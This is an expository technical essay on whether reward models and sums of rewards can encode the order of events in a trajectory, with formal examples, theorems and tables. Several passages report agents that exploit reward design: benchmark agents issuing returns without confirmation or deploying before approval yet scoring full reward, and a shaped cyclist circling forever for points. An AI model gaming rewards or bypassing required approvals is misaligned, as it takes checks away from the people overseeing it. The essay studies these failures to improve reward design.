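# Whether reward models should represent the order of events in a trajectory

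## Trajectories, rewards and what it means for order to count

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model that operates software, by giving numerical rewards for its behaviour. Writing those rewards by hand is difficult for most real tasks, so developers often train a reward model, which is a learned function that scores behaviour. They usually fit it so that its scores agree with how people compare pairs of behaviours. Two behaviours can contain the same events in a different order.

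Suppose that on Monday a software agent gets a reviewer's approval for a change to a live service, then deploys it. On Tuesday it deploys a similar change and then gets approval. Both runs contain one approval and one deployment, and both end with new code in service and an approval on file. Most people responsible for such a service would accept Monday's run but object to Tuesday's, because on Tuesday the reviewer had no chance to stop the deployment. Whether a reward model scores the two runs differently depends on how it turns a sequence into a number and how much the description of each moment contains.

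### The basic terms

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out in the form used in work on human feedback. At each step the agent is in a state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. For the deploying agent, a state might be "tests passed, no approval yet" and an action might be "request review". A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For example, a policy might be to request review in that state with probability 0.95 and deploy at once with probability 0.05.

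A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Here, a stage is one state or one contiguous segment of a trajectory, treated as a unit that could be moved to another place in the sequence.

A per-state reward depends only on the current state (and action), for instance 5 points for every step on which the service is up. A transition reward also depends on the next state, for instance a penalty whenever the service goes from up to down. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, count both as Markov rewards. A reward that depends on earlier history is non-Markovian.

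The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here H is the number of steps, r is the reward at each step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Rewards of 2, 0 and 5 give a return of 7 without discounting (γ = 1). With γ = 0.9, the last reward contributes 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, so the return is 6.05.

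People rarely supply numbers like these. They look at two trajectories and say which they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry model connects such choices to scores:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1. It depends only on the difference between the two returns, so returns of 7 and 5 give about 0.88, as do returns of 107 and 105, and equal returns give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

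Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and scored each clip by adding up the predicted rewards for its steps, without discounting. They noted in a footnote that leaving out discounting could be read as treating the human as "indifferent about when things happen", and that explicit discounting would also have been reasonable. In another footnote, they allowed for a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations. For Atari games, they computed the reward from only the preceding four observations.

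The field's best-known recipe therefore made an assumption about order from the start, though only two footnotes address it. The assumption is probably harmless for clips of a second or two, but its use has continued beyond them. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) still gives the sum of per-step predictions inside Bradley–Terry as the common form in preference-based reinforcement learning.

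Reward models for chatbots, by contrast, usually give one score to a complete response, which is treated as a single action with no discounting, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Because this score isn't a sum over steps, it can depend on the order of events, but whether it does depends on what the model learned.

### Two paths with the same stages

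A small numerical example keeps the issue apart from any particular task. Let each stage of a trajectory have a value that says how good things are at that stage taken alone, and compare two trajectories:

- the rising path: 4, 1, 5, 9, 6
- the falling path: 4, 9, 5, 1, 6

Both trajectories start at 4, end at 6, pass through the same five stages and add up to 25. They differ only in the middle, where one rises from 1 to 9 and the other falls from 9 to 1.

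If the score is the plain sum of the stage values, Bradley–Terry predicts that people choose each path half the time. If nine people in ten actually chose the rising path, the two scores would have to differ by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, but the plain sum gives a difference of zero. Replacing the values 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 with any other five numbers does not help, because each path would still contain each number once and the sums would still be equal.

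### Additive, history-dependent, order-sensitive

Additivity, history dependence and order sensitivity are three separate properties, so a sum does not necessarily ignore order, and history-dependent rewards are not necessarily the remedy if it does. A score is additive if it is a sum of rewards given at each step. The reward at a step is history-dependent if it depends on what came earlier. The score as a whole is order-sensitive if rearranging the same stages can change it, and order-blind if rearranging them never does. The two paths show how these properties can occur separately.

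| Score | Additive? | Does the step reward use history? | Rising path | Falling path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of stage values | yes | no | 25 | 25 |
| The same sum, discounted | yes | no | lower | higher |
| 1 point the first time the path reaches 9 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point for reaching 9 after having been at 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Highest stage value | no | no step rewards | 9 | 9 |
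| Longest unbroken climb, in steps | no | no step rewards | 2 | 1 |

A sum of per-state rewards can therefore depend on order, because discounting gives early stages more weight and so favours the path that reaches 9 early.

The row about reaching 9 for the first time follows a standard example from *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011), in which the agent is rewarded only the first time it achieves a goal. That reward is non-Markovian because being at the goal does not determine whether this is the first visit. Yet the undiscounted total is the same wherever in the sequence the first visit falls, so a reward can depend on history without making order count.

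Requiring the visit to 1 beforehand changes this. The same structure appears in the coffee task of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), where an agent on a grid earns one point for going to the coffee machine and then to the office, and nothing otherwise. Being in the office earns the point only if the agent has already visited the coffee machine, so position alone cannot determine the reward.

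If the reward at each step can depend on the full history, any score for a finite trajectory can be written as a sum of step rewards. One can assign zero to every step but the last, and assign the entire score to the last step as a function of everything that came before. Even the longest climb becomes additive this way. The claim that sums of rewards cannot express a preference is therefore meaningful only with a limit on what each reward may depend on.

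### What the state records

That limit depends partly on how states are defined. If the deploying agent's state records only the current event (idle, getting approval or deploying), Monday's run is idle, approval, deploy, and Tuesday's is idle, deploy, approval. Any per-state reward, summed without discounting, gives the two runs the same total.

We can now describe each moment by whether the change has approval and which code is live. On Monday the agent passes through "no approval, old code", then "approval, old code", then "approval, new code". On Tuesday the middle state is "no approval, new code". A per-state reward of −10 on that state and 0 everywhere else gives Monday a return of 0 and Tuesday a return of −10. The returns now differ even though the reward depends only on the current state and the sum has no discount.

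Strictly, the two runs no longer pass through the same states. Deploying with approval and deploying without it are now different stages, so the difference in order has become a difference in content. Whether a reward is order-blind therefore always depends on how the states are described, and people who disagree about whether ordinary rewards can handle order are sometimes just assuming different states. Gaon and Brafman (2019) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* that a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) suggests that non-Markovian tasks are arguably the norm in practice. That is plausible for the states engineers tend to write down, but much less so for states that include a log of past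 events.

Often the state is missing only a small amount of information about the past. For a reward given only the first time a goal is achieved, Thiébaux and colleagues add one bit to the state to record whether the goal has already been true, so the reward no longer depends on history. Reward machines, which are finite automata that read events and store what matters about them, extend this idea to longer histories.

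The record also has to be in the state when scoring happens. Monday and Tuesday both end in the state "approval, new code", so a score computed from the end alone misses the fault even when the description includes both facts. *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, has this problem. Its score depends on whether the final database matches the correct one and whether the agent's replies contain the necessary information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who designed it, point out that an agent could issue a product return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still earn full reward.

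Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose a fuller description for the same kind of task, splitting the state into the stored database and a session part that records, among other things, whether the user has authenticated. A reward that reads both parts at every step could penalise a write to the database before authentication, which a reward that reads only the database could not do.

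In the confirmation example, though, the step is omitted rather than misplaced. Even an order-blind sum can reflect that omission if it adds a point whenever a confirmation occurs, because an agent that never asks for one scores lower. But an agent that asks after issuing the return still gets the point, so its score doesn't reflect the mistake.

### Reasons to care about order

The simplest reason order matters is that an earlier stage makes a later one possible. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) uses as a testbed Craft World, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft where the agent has to collect materials and construct tools or objects in a certain order. A prerequisite is a stage that must be complete before a later stage counts as progress. If the environment enforces prerequisites, a reward for the finished object may be enough, because an agent that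 works in the wrong order never finishes. A reward model that gives partial credit has to account for order, because it must distinguish real progress from motions that resemble a late stage but were made without completing the prerequisites.

Approval before deployment is different because deploying first is physically possible, but a rule forbids it. The instructions that companies give to software agents contain many such rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's instructions and then checks records of the agent's behaviour against them. One class of rules covers sequence, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing the account. Another lists pairs of actions that must not follow one another.

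A rule that requires review before a change is normally meant to prevent bad changes. The review often looks like a prerequisite, because it can prevent a bad change only if it comes first. But the rule also applies when the change would have been harmless. In those cases, a reward model that scores only consequences will give the same score whether the review comes before or after the change, so an agent trained on many such cases has no incentive to wait for the reviewer.

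It is hard to say how often agents break the required order, because the available measurements mix order with other faults. Cao and colleagues report that between 27% and 78% of the successes that τ-bench credited to three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) concealed some violation. These violations include misquoted policies and misreported data as well as forbidden actions, and the judge was GPT-5, one of the models under test. The result is good evidence that scoring the final state misses a great deal, but it is not an estimate of ordering errors. The "procedural" label in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults that agents commit without any attacker's involvement, comes closer. It covers agents that do the kind of thing the user asked for but skip a final confirmation or a key check, or get the order wrong. The benchmark's example is booking a hotel on request without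 confirming the final price and cancellation policy. Acting with no authorization for that class of action gets a separate label. The procedural label still doesn't separate missing steps from misplaced ones.

The remaining reason is that someone may value an order for itself. No stage in the rising path makes a later one possible, no rule requires that order, and both paths arrive at 6. A person who still prefers the rising path, perhaps because improvement seems preferable to decline, cares about the shape of the sequence. Isolating that preference requires holding fixed everything that follows from the order, which is difficult outside stylised examples. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) includes a comparison that partly fits this design. It forecasts people's corrections of a robot from the history of how good the robot's behaviour has been, once with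 the values in their true order and once with them shuffled, using the same forecasting model and settings. If the true order gave better forecasts, that would indicate that people react to the pattern as well as to the values. It would not show whether they value the pattern, because someone who watches a robot go from 9 to 5 to 1 also has good reason to expect the next stage to be worse.

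## What sums of rewards over states and transitions can distinguish

The plain sum gives the same total to any two trajectories with the same stages, not just to the rising and falling paths, and the reason shows which facts about a trajectory a sum of rewards retains. The proofs and calculations below come directly from the definition of the return, except where a paper is named.

### An undiscounted sum only counts stages

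Let $n_s(\tau)$ be the number of steps that trajectory τ spends in state s. Without discounting, we can collect the terms that belong to the same state:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r(s_h)=\sum_{s} n_s(\tau)\,r(s)$$

Rearranging the stages doesn't change how many times each state occurs, so the sum cannot change. The same proof works for rewards that also depend on the action, if we count state–action pairs instead of states and each action moves with its state. It also works for stages that last several steps, because moving a stage moves all of its steps.

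Conversely, if two trajectories visit some state a different number of times, a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else gives them different totals. Undiscounted per-state rewards can therefore distinguish two trajectories exactly when their state visit counts differ.

More training data does not help. In the earlier example of the deploying agent, when the state records only the current event, both runs have the same counts. Even if every annotator prefers the run with approval first, the Bradley–Terry probability stays at 0.5 and each comparison adds a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, whatever the reward function is. A pair on which annotators were evenly split would add the same loss, so a developer who looked only at the training loss could mistake a unanimous preference about order for noise.

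### Discounting favours high rewards early

A discount factor gives each position its own weight, which breaks the tie. Suppose stage a is at position i and stage b at a later position j, counting from 0. Together they contribute $\gamma^i r_a+\gamma^j r_b$ to the return. If they trade places, they contribute $\gamma^i r_b+\gamma^j r_a$, and nothing else changes. The original order therefore beats the swapped one by

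$$(\gamma^{i}-\gamma^{j})(r_a-r_b)$$

For γ between 0 and 1, the first factor is positive, so the original order wins exactly when a has the higher reward.

The two paths differ by one such swap, between the stages worth 1 and 9 at positions 1 and 3. At γ = 0.9, the rising path scores 19.45 and the falling path 20.82. The gap is (0.9 − 0.729) × 8, or about 1.37, so under Bradley–Terry about 80% of people would choose the falling path. At γ = 1.1 the ranking reverses, and the rising path scores 31.91 and the falling path 30.07. The usual definition excludes discount factors above 1 because they can make the return of an endless task grow without limit, but the return of a five-step trajectory stays finite.

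The ranking of trajectories depends on both the reward and the discount factor, so *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) treats the two as a pair.

Applying the swap formula repeatedly shows that, for any fixed set of stages and γ below 1, the best order runs from the highest reward to the lowest, and the worst order is the reverse. This ranking suits someone who wants good things soon, but it has no particular connection with prerequisites, rules about sequence or a preference for improvement.

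Training might compensate for this by changing the rewards of the stages. If nine people in ten chose the rising path and γ were 0.9, fitting this comparison would require $0.171\,(r_1-r_9)=2.2$, where $r_1$ and $r_9$ are the model's rewards for the stages worth 1 and 9. The stage worth 1 would need a reward about 12.8 points higher than the stage worth 9. The model would then rate a trajectory that stays at 1 throughout above one that stays at 9. Other comparisons in the data would presumably move the rewards back towards sensible values, but the model would then get the order wrong again.

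Discounted per-state rewards cannot express some preferences about order, even if the rewards are distorted. Suppose a cook with one pan must make a fish dish (F) and a dessert (D), in either order, and wash the pan (W) in between. The state records only what the cook is doing now. With a discount factor γ below 1, ranking F-W-D above F-D-W requires W to have a higher reward than D, but ranking D-W-F above W-D-F requires D to have a higher reward than W. A discount factor above 1 reverses both requirements, so they still conflict. When γ = 1, the trajectories tie because they all contain the same three stages.

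### Why one of each cannot come out on top

Discounting ranks the deploying agent's two runs correctly if approval earns more than deployment. With 1 point for approval, none for deployment and γ = 0.9, approving first scores 0.9 and deploying first scores 0.81. But with these rewards, the agent would earn more by getting a second approval than by deploying.

Write A for approval and B for deployment, and consider runs of two steps. A sensible ranking puts AB above both AA, which never deploys anything, and BB, which deploys twice without approval. A discounted per-state reward would have to satisfy

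$$r_A+\gamma r_B>r_A+\gamma r_A \quad\text{and}\quad r_A+\gamma r_B>r_B+\gamma r_B$$

Subtracting the shared terms turns the first inequality into $r_B>r_A$ and the second into $r_A>r_B$. No reward satisfies both, for any positive discount factor. (At γ = 0 the second step doesn't count and AB ties with AA.)

Rewards that depend on the step number solve this case. If approval earns 1 point at the first step, deployment earns 1 point at the second, and nothing else earns points, then AB scores 2, AA and BB score 1 each, and BA scores 0. This amounts to adding a clock to the state. A clock also solves the cook's problem if washing earns a point at the second of the three steps.

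Rewards that depend on the time step can also capture order in longer runs. Suppose a run contains exactly one approval, at step i, and one deployment, at step j. A reward of −i for the approval and +j for the deployment adds up to j − i, which is positive exactly when approval comes first. However, this reward also gives the agent an incentive to wait as long as possible between approval and deployment.

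Now suppose that A and B are inspections of two machines, and that a supervisor wants both machines inspected but doesn't care which is first. AB and BA should both rank above AA and BB. Writing $r_0$ and $r_1$ for the rewards at the two steps, we get

$$R(AB)+R(BA)=r_0(A)+r_1(B)+r_0(B)+r_1(A)=R(AA)+R(BB)$$

If AB and BA each scored more than both AA and BB, the total for AB and BA would be larger than the total for AA and BB. But the two totals must be equal, so even a separate reward for every step number cannot express the supervisor's preference.

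This preference treats AB and BA alike, so it does not depend on order. A sum of per-state rewards cannot represent it because the value of inspecting one machine depends on whether the agent inspects the other, and a per-state reward cannot capture that dependence, even with a clock. Human comparisons can therefore fail to fit such a sum even when people don't care about order.

### Transition rewards and the steps in between

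A transition reward can give points to a deployment that immediately follows an approval. Without discounting, the sum of these rewards depends only on how often each transition occurs, by the same argument as for single states. Giving one point for going from 5 to 9 is enough to distinguish the rising path from the falling path, because the two have no transitions in common.

Real trajectories usually contain other steps between the events that matter. Let x be an idle step, a an approval and b a deployment:

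| Trajectory | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|
| x-a-x-b-x | xa, ax, xb, bx |
| x-b-x-a-x | xb, bx, xa, ax |

The two runs contain the same pairs, so every undiscounted transition reward scores them equally. As before, discounting separates them only by favouring the run in which the higher-reward event comes earlier.

A reward that depends on three consecutive stages can distinguish these two runs, because only the first contains a-x-b and only the second contains b-x-a. It cannot do so if there are two idle steps before, between and after the events. In general, a reward that depends on k consecutive stages fails if there are at least k − 1 idle steps in each of those places. The Atari reward that Christiano and colleagues summed without discounting has this limitation, because it read four observations at a time. If two events are too far apart to fit within four observations, it can respond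 to their order only if the screen still shows some trace of the first when the second happens, as a game's score display sometimes does.

### Rewards for progress cancel along the way

One of the most natural transition rewards measures progress, such as the change in stage value from one step to the next. The changes are −3, +4, +4 and −3 on the rising path, and +5, −4, −4 and +5 on the falling path. Both add up to 2, the difference between the starting value of 4 and the final value of 6.

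The general form of this reward comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Extra rewards can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns an extra 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

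Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Their method takes any function Φ that assigns each state a number, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potentials along the road in Klassen's example are 0, 3, 6 and 9, moving back loses the 3 points gained by moving forward, so the round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did without shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition may change it without further assumptions about the environment. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the extra rewards should add up to zero around any cycle.

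Potential-based rewards have a striking consequence for order. Over a trajectory with N transitions,

$$\sum_{h=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{h}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h)\big)=\gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Arriving in an intermediate state $s_k$ adds $\gamma^{k}\Phi(s_k)$ and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so the sum telescopes to the potential terms for the first and last states. Grześ (2017) derives this result for trajectories of finite length in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

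With stage values as potentials and γ = 0.9, both paths score 0.6561 × 6 − 4, or about −0.06. Discounting broke the tie for per-state rewards but does not break this one, because the factor γ inside the reward offsets the discount outside it. If a developer leaves out the inner γ and discounts the plain changes, early rewards again count for more, and the rising path scores 1.65 while the falling path scores 1.81.

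These rewards ignore everything in the middle of a trajectory, including the order of its stages and, if γ = 1, their number. This is an advantage for shaping, since an aid to learning should not introduce new preferences about the route, but a defect if the same rewards are used to judge the route. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) proves conversely that, under standard axioms of rational choice, a difference of potentials can represent any preferences that depend only on where trajectories start and end.

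Shaping can change which final state an agent prefers if the final states have different potentials. In an example by Grześ, one final state has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the first state whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops. All trajectories from the same start then receive the same total from shaping, so shaping can't distinguish between them.

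Telescoping also occurs in current methods for training software agents. *RewardFlow* (2026) rewards each action by the change in a potential, which is 1 at a successful end and 0 at states from which no observed path leads to success. Its proof that successful trajectories outscore failed ones relies on telescoping, because the total rewards of two trajectories from the same start differ only by the potentials of their final states. A failed run that times out in a promising state can still end with a positive potential. Telescoping also means that two deployment runs from the same start would receive the same total reward if they ended in the same state, with new code in service and an approval on file. Individual actions in the two runs can still receive different rewards, and the method normalises those rewards before training, so their totals no longer telescope. The same cancellation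 affects a robot reward based on changes in a learned progress score.

A potential can reflect order if the final state records it. Klassen describes a grid from the paper by Ng and colleagues in which the agent must collect numbered flags in sequence. The state includes which flags the agent has collected, and the potential rises with the number collected. A flag visited too early doesn't count, so an agent that visits the flags in the wrong order ends with a lower potential.

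### Counting losses double

Telescoping requires gains and losses to have equal weight. If every loss counts double, the changes on the rising path become −6, +4, +4 and −6, for a total of −4. On the falling path they become +5, −8, −8 and +5, for a total of −6. The rising path now scores higher, even though the reward uses no history or discounting.

This reward distinguishes the two paths by their total decline, wherever in the trajectory it happens, rather than by whether they improve. The ordinary changes add up to 2 on both paths, and doubling the losses subtracts the sum of all the drops once more. The rising path drops by 3 twice and the falling path by 4 twice, so their totals are 2 − 6 = −4 and 2 − 8 = −6.

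The advantage disappears if both paths start and end at 5, as in (5, 1, 5, 9, 5) and (5, 9, 5, 1, 5). Each path now drops by 4 twice and scores −8. These are the trajectories x-a-x-b-x and x-b-x-a-x with x = 5, a = 1 and b = 9, so no undiscounted transition reward can distinguish them. The original paths scored differently only because their end values made the jumps different sizes. If people do prefer improvement over time, a reward that doubles losses will sometimes match that preference by luck.

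### Testing whether a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues asked the general question of whether, given an environment and a ranking of trajectories, any Markov reward can reproduce the ranking. They focused on Markov rewards partly because these are standard and partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with length that rewards for whole histories may be hard to learn. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) adds that much of the history of rewards has had more to do with computational convenience than with what rewards can express. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by combining solutions to shorter ones.

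Abel and colleagues define a trajectory ordering as a partial ordering of trajectories that consist of N state–action pairs and begin in the same state. A partial ordering may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. A reward function realises the ordering if the discounted returns over those N steps rank the trajectories the same way. One of their examples is reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

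Their impossibility theorem shows that, for some combinations of environment and ordering, no Markov reward realises the ordering. The proof uses two states and two actions. The agent acts once in the first state and then once in the second, and the good trajectories are those in which it takes different actions. This has the same structure as the supervisor's problem with the two machines. Each state occurs at only one step, so a reward on state–action pairs is as flexible as one that also depends on the time step, and the returns of the two good trajectories still have the same sum as those of the two bad ones. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor would not help.

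The theorem gives weaker support for order-sensitive rewards than its subject might suggest, because the good trajectories contain different state–action pairs, so neither is a rearrangement of the other. If we look only at the actions, both orders are equally good under the preference. The example of the cook's pan is more relevant because its conflict arises among rearrangements of the same stages.

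Their method for deciding whether a reward exists is more useful in practice. It converts each trajectory into a list of numbers that record how often each state–action pair occurs, with each occurrence discounted by its position in the trajectory. Multiplying these numbers by the corresponding rewards and adding up gives the return, so "this trajectory is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a standard optimisation method for such inequalities, then computes rewards that satisfy all of them with the largest possible margin. A suitable reward exists only if this margin is positive, in which case the program has found one. The computation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

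For the deploying agent with event-only states and no discounting, both runs become identical lists, so the margin is zero. Other failures appear only when several comparisons are combined. If all comparisons are strict, Gordan's theorem, a classical result about linear inequalities, implies that no reward satisfies them all if and only if some weighting of the comparisons gives the preferred and rejected trajectories the same total discounted visits. In the cook's case, counting the comparison between F-W-D and F-D-W once and the comparison between D-W-F and W-D-F γ times makes these totals equal. When the test fails, a designer can therefore inspect the specific comparisons that conflict.

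The method has practical limits:

- Polynomial time refers to the size of the ordering, and orderings can be huge. Two actions over 20 steps already give 1,048,576 action sequences.
- The rewards must be free to take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard, so that an efficient general algorithm probably doesn't exist, when rewards can take only finitely many values. They show this for rankings of policies.
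- Human comparisons contain contradictions. If two annotators disagree about one pair, no score of any kind satisfies both, so a failed test on raw data says little about order. One would have to run it on majority preferences or something similar.

Abel and colleagues tested how often a suitable reward exists for sets of acceptable policies, not for trajectory orderings. For each setting, they sampled 200 random sets in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward made the acceptable policies best. They used a strict criterion, which requires all acceptable policies to tie for first place, and a looser one, which only requires each to beat every unacceptable policy. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward was higher under the looser criterion. It fell as the acceptable policies became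 more different from one another and, according to the paper's appendix, as the sets became larger.

These experiments are good evidence that the failures aren't confined to contrived cases, at least for randomly chosen tasks. The tasks people want done aren't random, and could be easier or harder to express. Abel and colleagues expect the findings to extend to trajectory orderings "with little complication", but they did not test this.

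Later work has been more precise about policies than about trajectories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give one counterexample for each type of task but no general conditions under which a reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives exact conditions for sets of acceptable policies, and shows that several reward functions used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. It leaves preferences among trajectories to future work.

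For trajectories, we can count the smallest case by hand. The four runs AA, AB, BA and BB have 24 possible rankings without ties, and each type of reward can produce some of them:

| Type of reward | Rankings it can produce, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Per-state, undiscounted | 0 |
| Per-state, with a fixed discount factor between 0 and 1 | 2 |
| Per-state, with any positive discount factor | 4 |
| Per-state, with separate rewards for each step number | 8 |
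| Transition, undiscounted | 24 |

An undiscounted per-state reward can't produce any of the 24 strict rankings of the runs AA, AB, BA and BB, because AB and BA always tie. A fixed discount factor below 1 allows only the ranking AA, AB, BA, BB and its reverse, so AB is never first. With a clock, eight rankings are possible, and the two that put AB first also put BA last. A transition reward can produce all 24 because each run is a single transition. If there is an idle step before, between and after the two events, an undiscounted transition reward can't produce any of them.

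## Which preferences a sum of rewards can represent

So far we have started with a type of reward and calculated which rankings it can produce. Decision theorists instead start with a person's preferences and ask what conditions they must satisfy for a sum of rewards to represent them. We can then ask whether someone who cares about order has any reason to accept those conditions.

### Preferences among lotteries

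Because environments are partly random, choosing a policy means choosing a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. One policy for the deploying agent might lead to approval and then deployment with probability 0.95, and to deployment alone with probability 0.05. Choices among lotteries show how strong a preference is, because someone who would risk a lot to get one trajectory instead of another must care a lot about the difference.

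Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility has four axioms about lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: the person prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
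- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u gives each trajectory a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

These axioms don't restrict how preferences depend on the order of events. Each trajectory has its own utility, which could be 10 for the rising path and 0 for the falling path. Any such utility can still be written as a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on the whole history, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that computing such rewards may require a complete memory of that history.

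Some strict views about order violate continuity. For example, a supervisor might refuse any chance of an unapproved deployment, however small the chance and however large the gain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends an older theorem by Hausner to such cases. Without continuity, each utility may have to be a list of numbers, and two lists are ranked by the first entry where they differ, as words are in a dictionary.

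### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom to the four. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in the state where lotteries L and M both begin, and let the dot mean "followed by":

$$\tau\cdot L\succsim\tau\cdot M\iff L\succsim M$$

This is memorylessness: the past never reverses a preference between two continuations. Together with the other axioms, it holds if and only if the utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ has the form

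$$u(t\cdot\tau)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(\tau),\qquad m(t)>0$$

The proof uses the fact that putting t in front of every lottery leaves their ranking unchanged. The utilities with and without t therefore represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in their zero, which gives r(t), and their unit, which gives m(t). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a decision process with these rewards and multipliers an affine-reward MDP.

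Memorylessness allows the past to change how strong a preference is. Their additivity axiom rules this out by requiring that a different past never change a comparison, even if that past occurs in only one branch of a lottery. All multipliers can then be 1, and the utility is a plain sum of rewards. Under path-obliviousness, their strongest condition, every route between the same two states is equally good, which gives the difference of potentials described earlier.

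Bowling and colleagues use a different condition, temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all L and M, the person is indifferent between these two lotteries:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot L)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}M\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot M)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}L$$

Suppose that γ(t) = 1, t is an approval, L is a deployment and M is an idle step. The first lottery yields either approval followed by deployment or an idle step alone, each with probability 1/2. The second yields either approval followed by an idle step or deployment alone, also with probability 1/2 each. Approval and deployment are equally likely in both lotteries, but deployment follows approval only in the first. The condition requires indifference between the two lotteries, which someone who wants approval before deployment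 would reject.

A smaller γ(t) does not help. In terms of utility, the condition becomes

$$u(t\cdot L)-u(t\cdot M)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(L)-u(M)\big)$$

If the person wants the agent to deploy after approval but would rather it idle without approval, the left side is positive and the bracket on the right is negative, so no nonnegative γ(t) can satisfy the equation. In the counterexample by Abel and colleagues, the good trajectories take different actions in two states. A sum of rewards can't represent that preference either, because the better second action again depends on what happened first.

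Bowling and colleagues prove that their condition and the four axioms hold exactly when a reward and a discount factor that both depend only on the current transition represent the preferences. If γ(t) may exceed 1, the condition is equivalent to memorylessness, and if it is always 1, to additivity. (The equivalence with memorylessness needs some care at γ(t) = 0, where later events no longer matter. Shakerinava and colleagues restate the axiom to allow for such terminal events.)

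The table applies these conditions to the two-step runs of approval (A) and deployment (B), with states that record nothing about the past:

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a step and what follows | What the past can change about a preference between continuations | Strict rankings of AA, AB, BA and BB, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any number | direction and strength | 24 |
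| Memorylessness | r + m × the rest | strength | 12 |
| Memorylessness with one fixed multiplier γ below 1 | r + γ × the rest | strength, by the same factor at every step | 2 |
| Additivity | r + the rest | nothing | 0 |
| Path-obliviousness | difference of potentials | nothing | 0 |

### What multipliers can and cannot express

An affine reward can put AB first, which a discounted per-state reward cannot. Let approval earn nothing and triple the value of everything after it, and let deployment earn 3 points and leave later values unchanged, so that $r_A=0$, $m_A=3$, $r_B=3$ and $m_B=1$. The scores are:

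- AB: 0 + 3 × 3 = 9
- BB: 3 + 1 × 3 = 6
- BA: 3 + 1 × 0 = 3
- AA: 0 + 3 × 0 = 0

Even separate rewards for each step number cannot produce this ranking.

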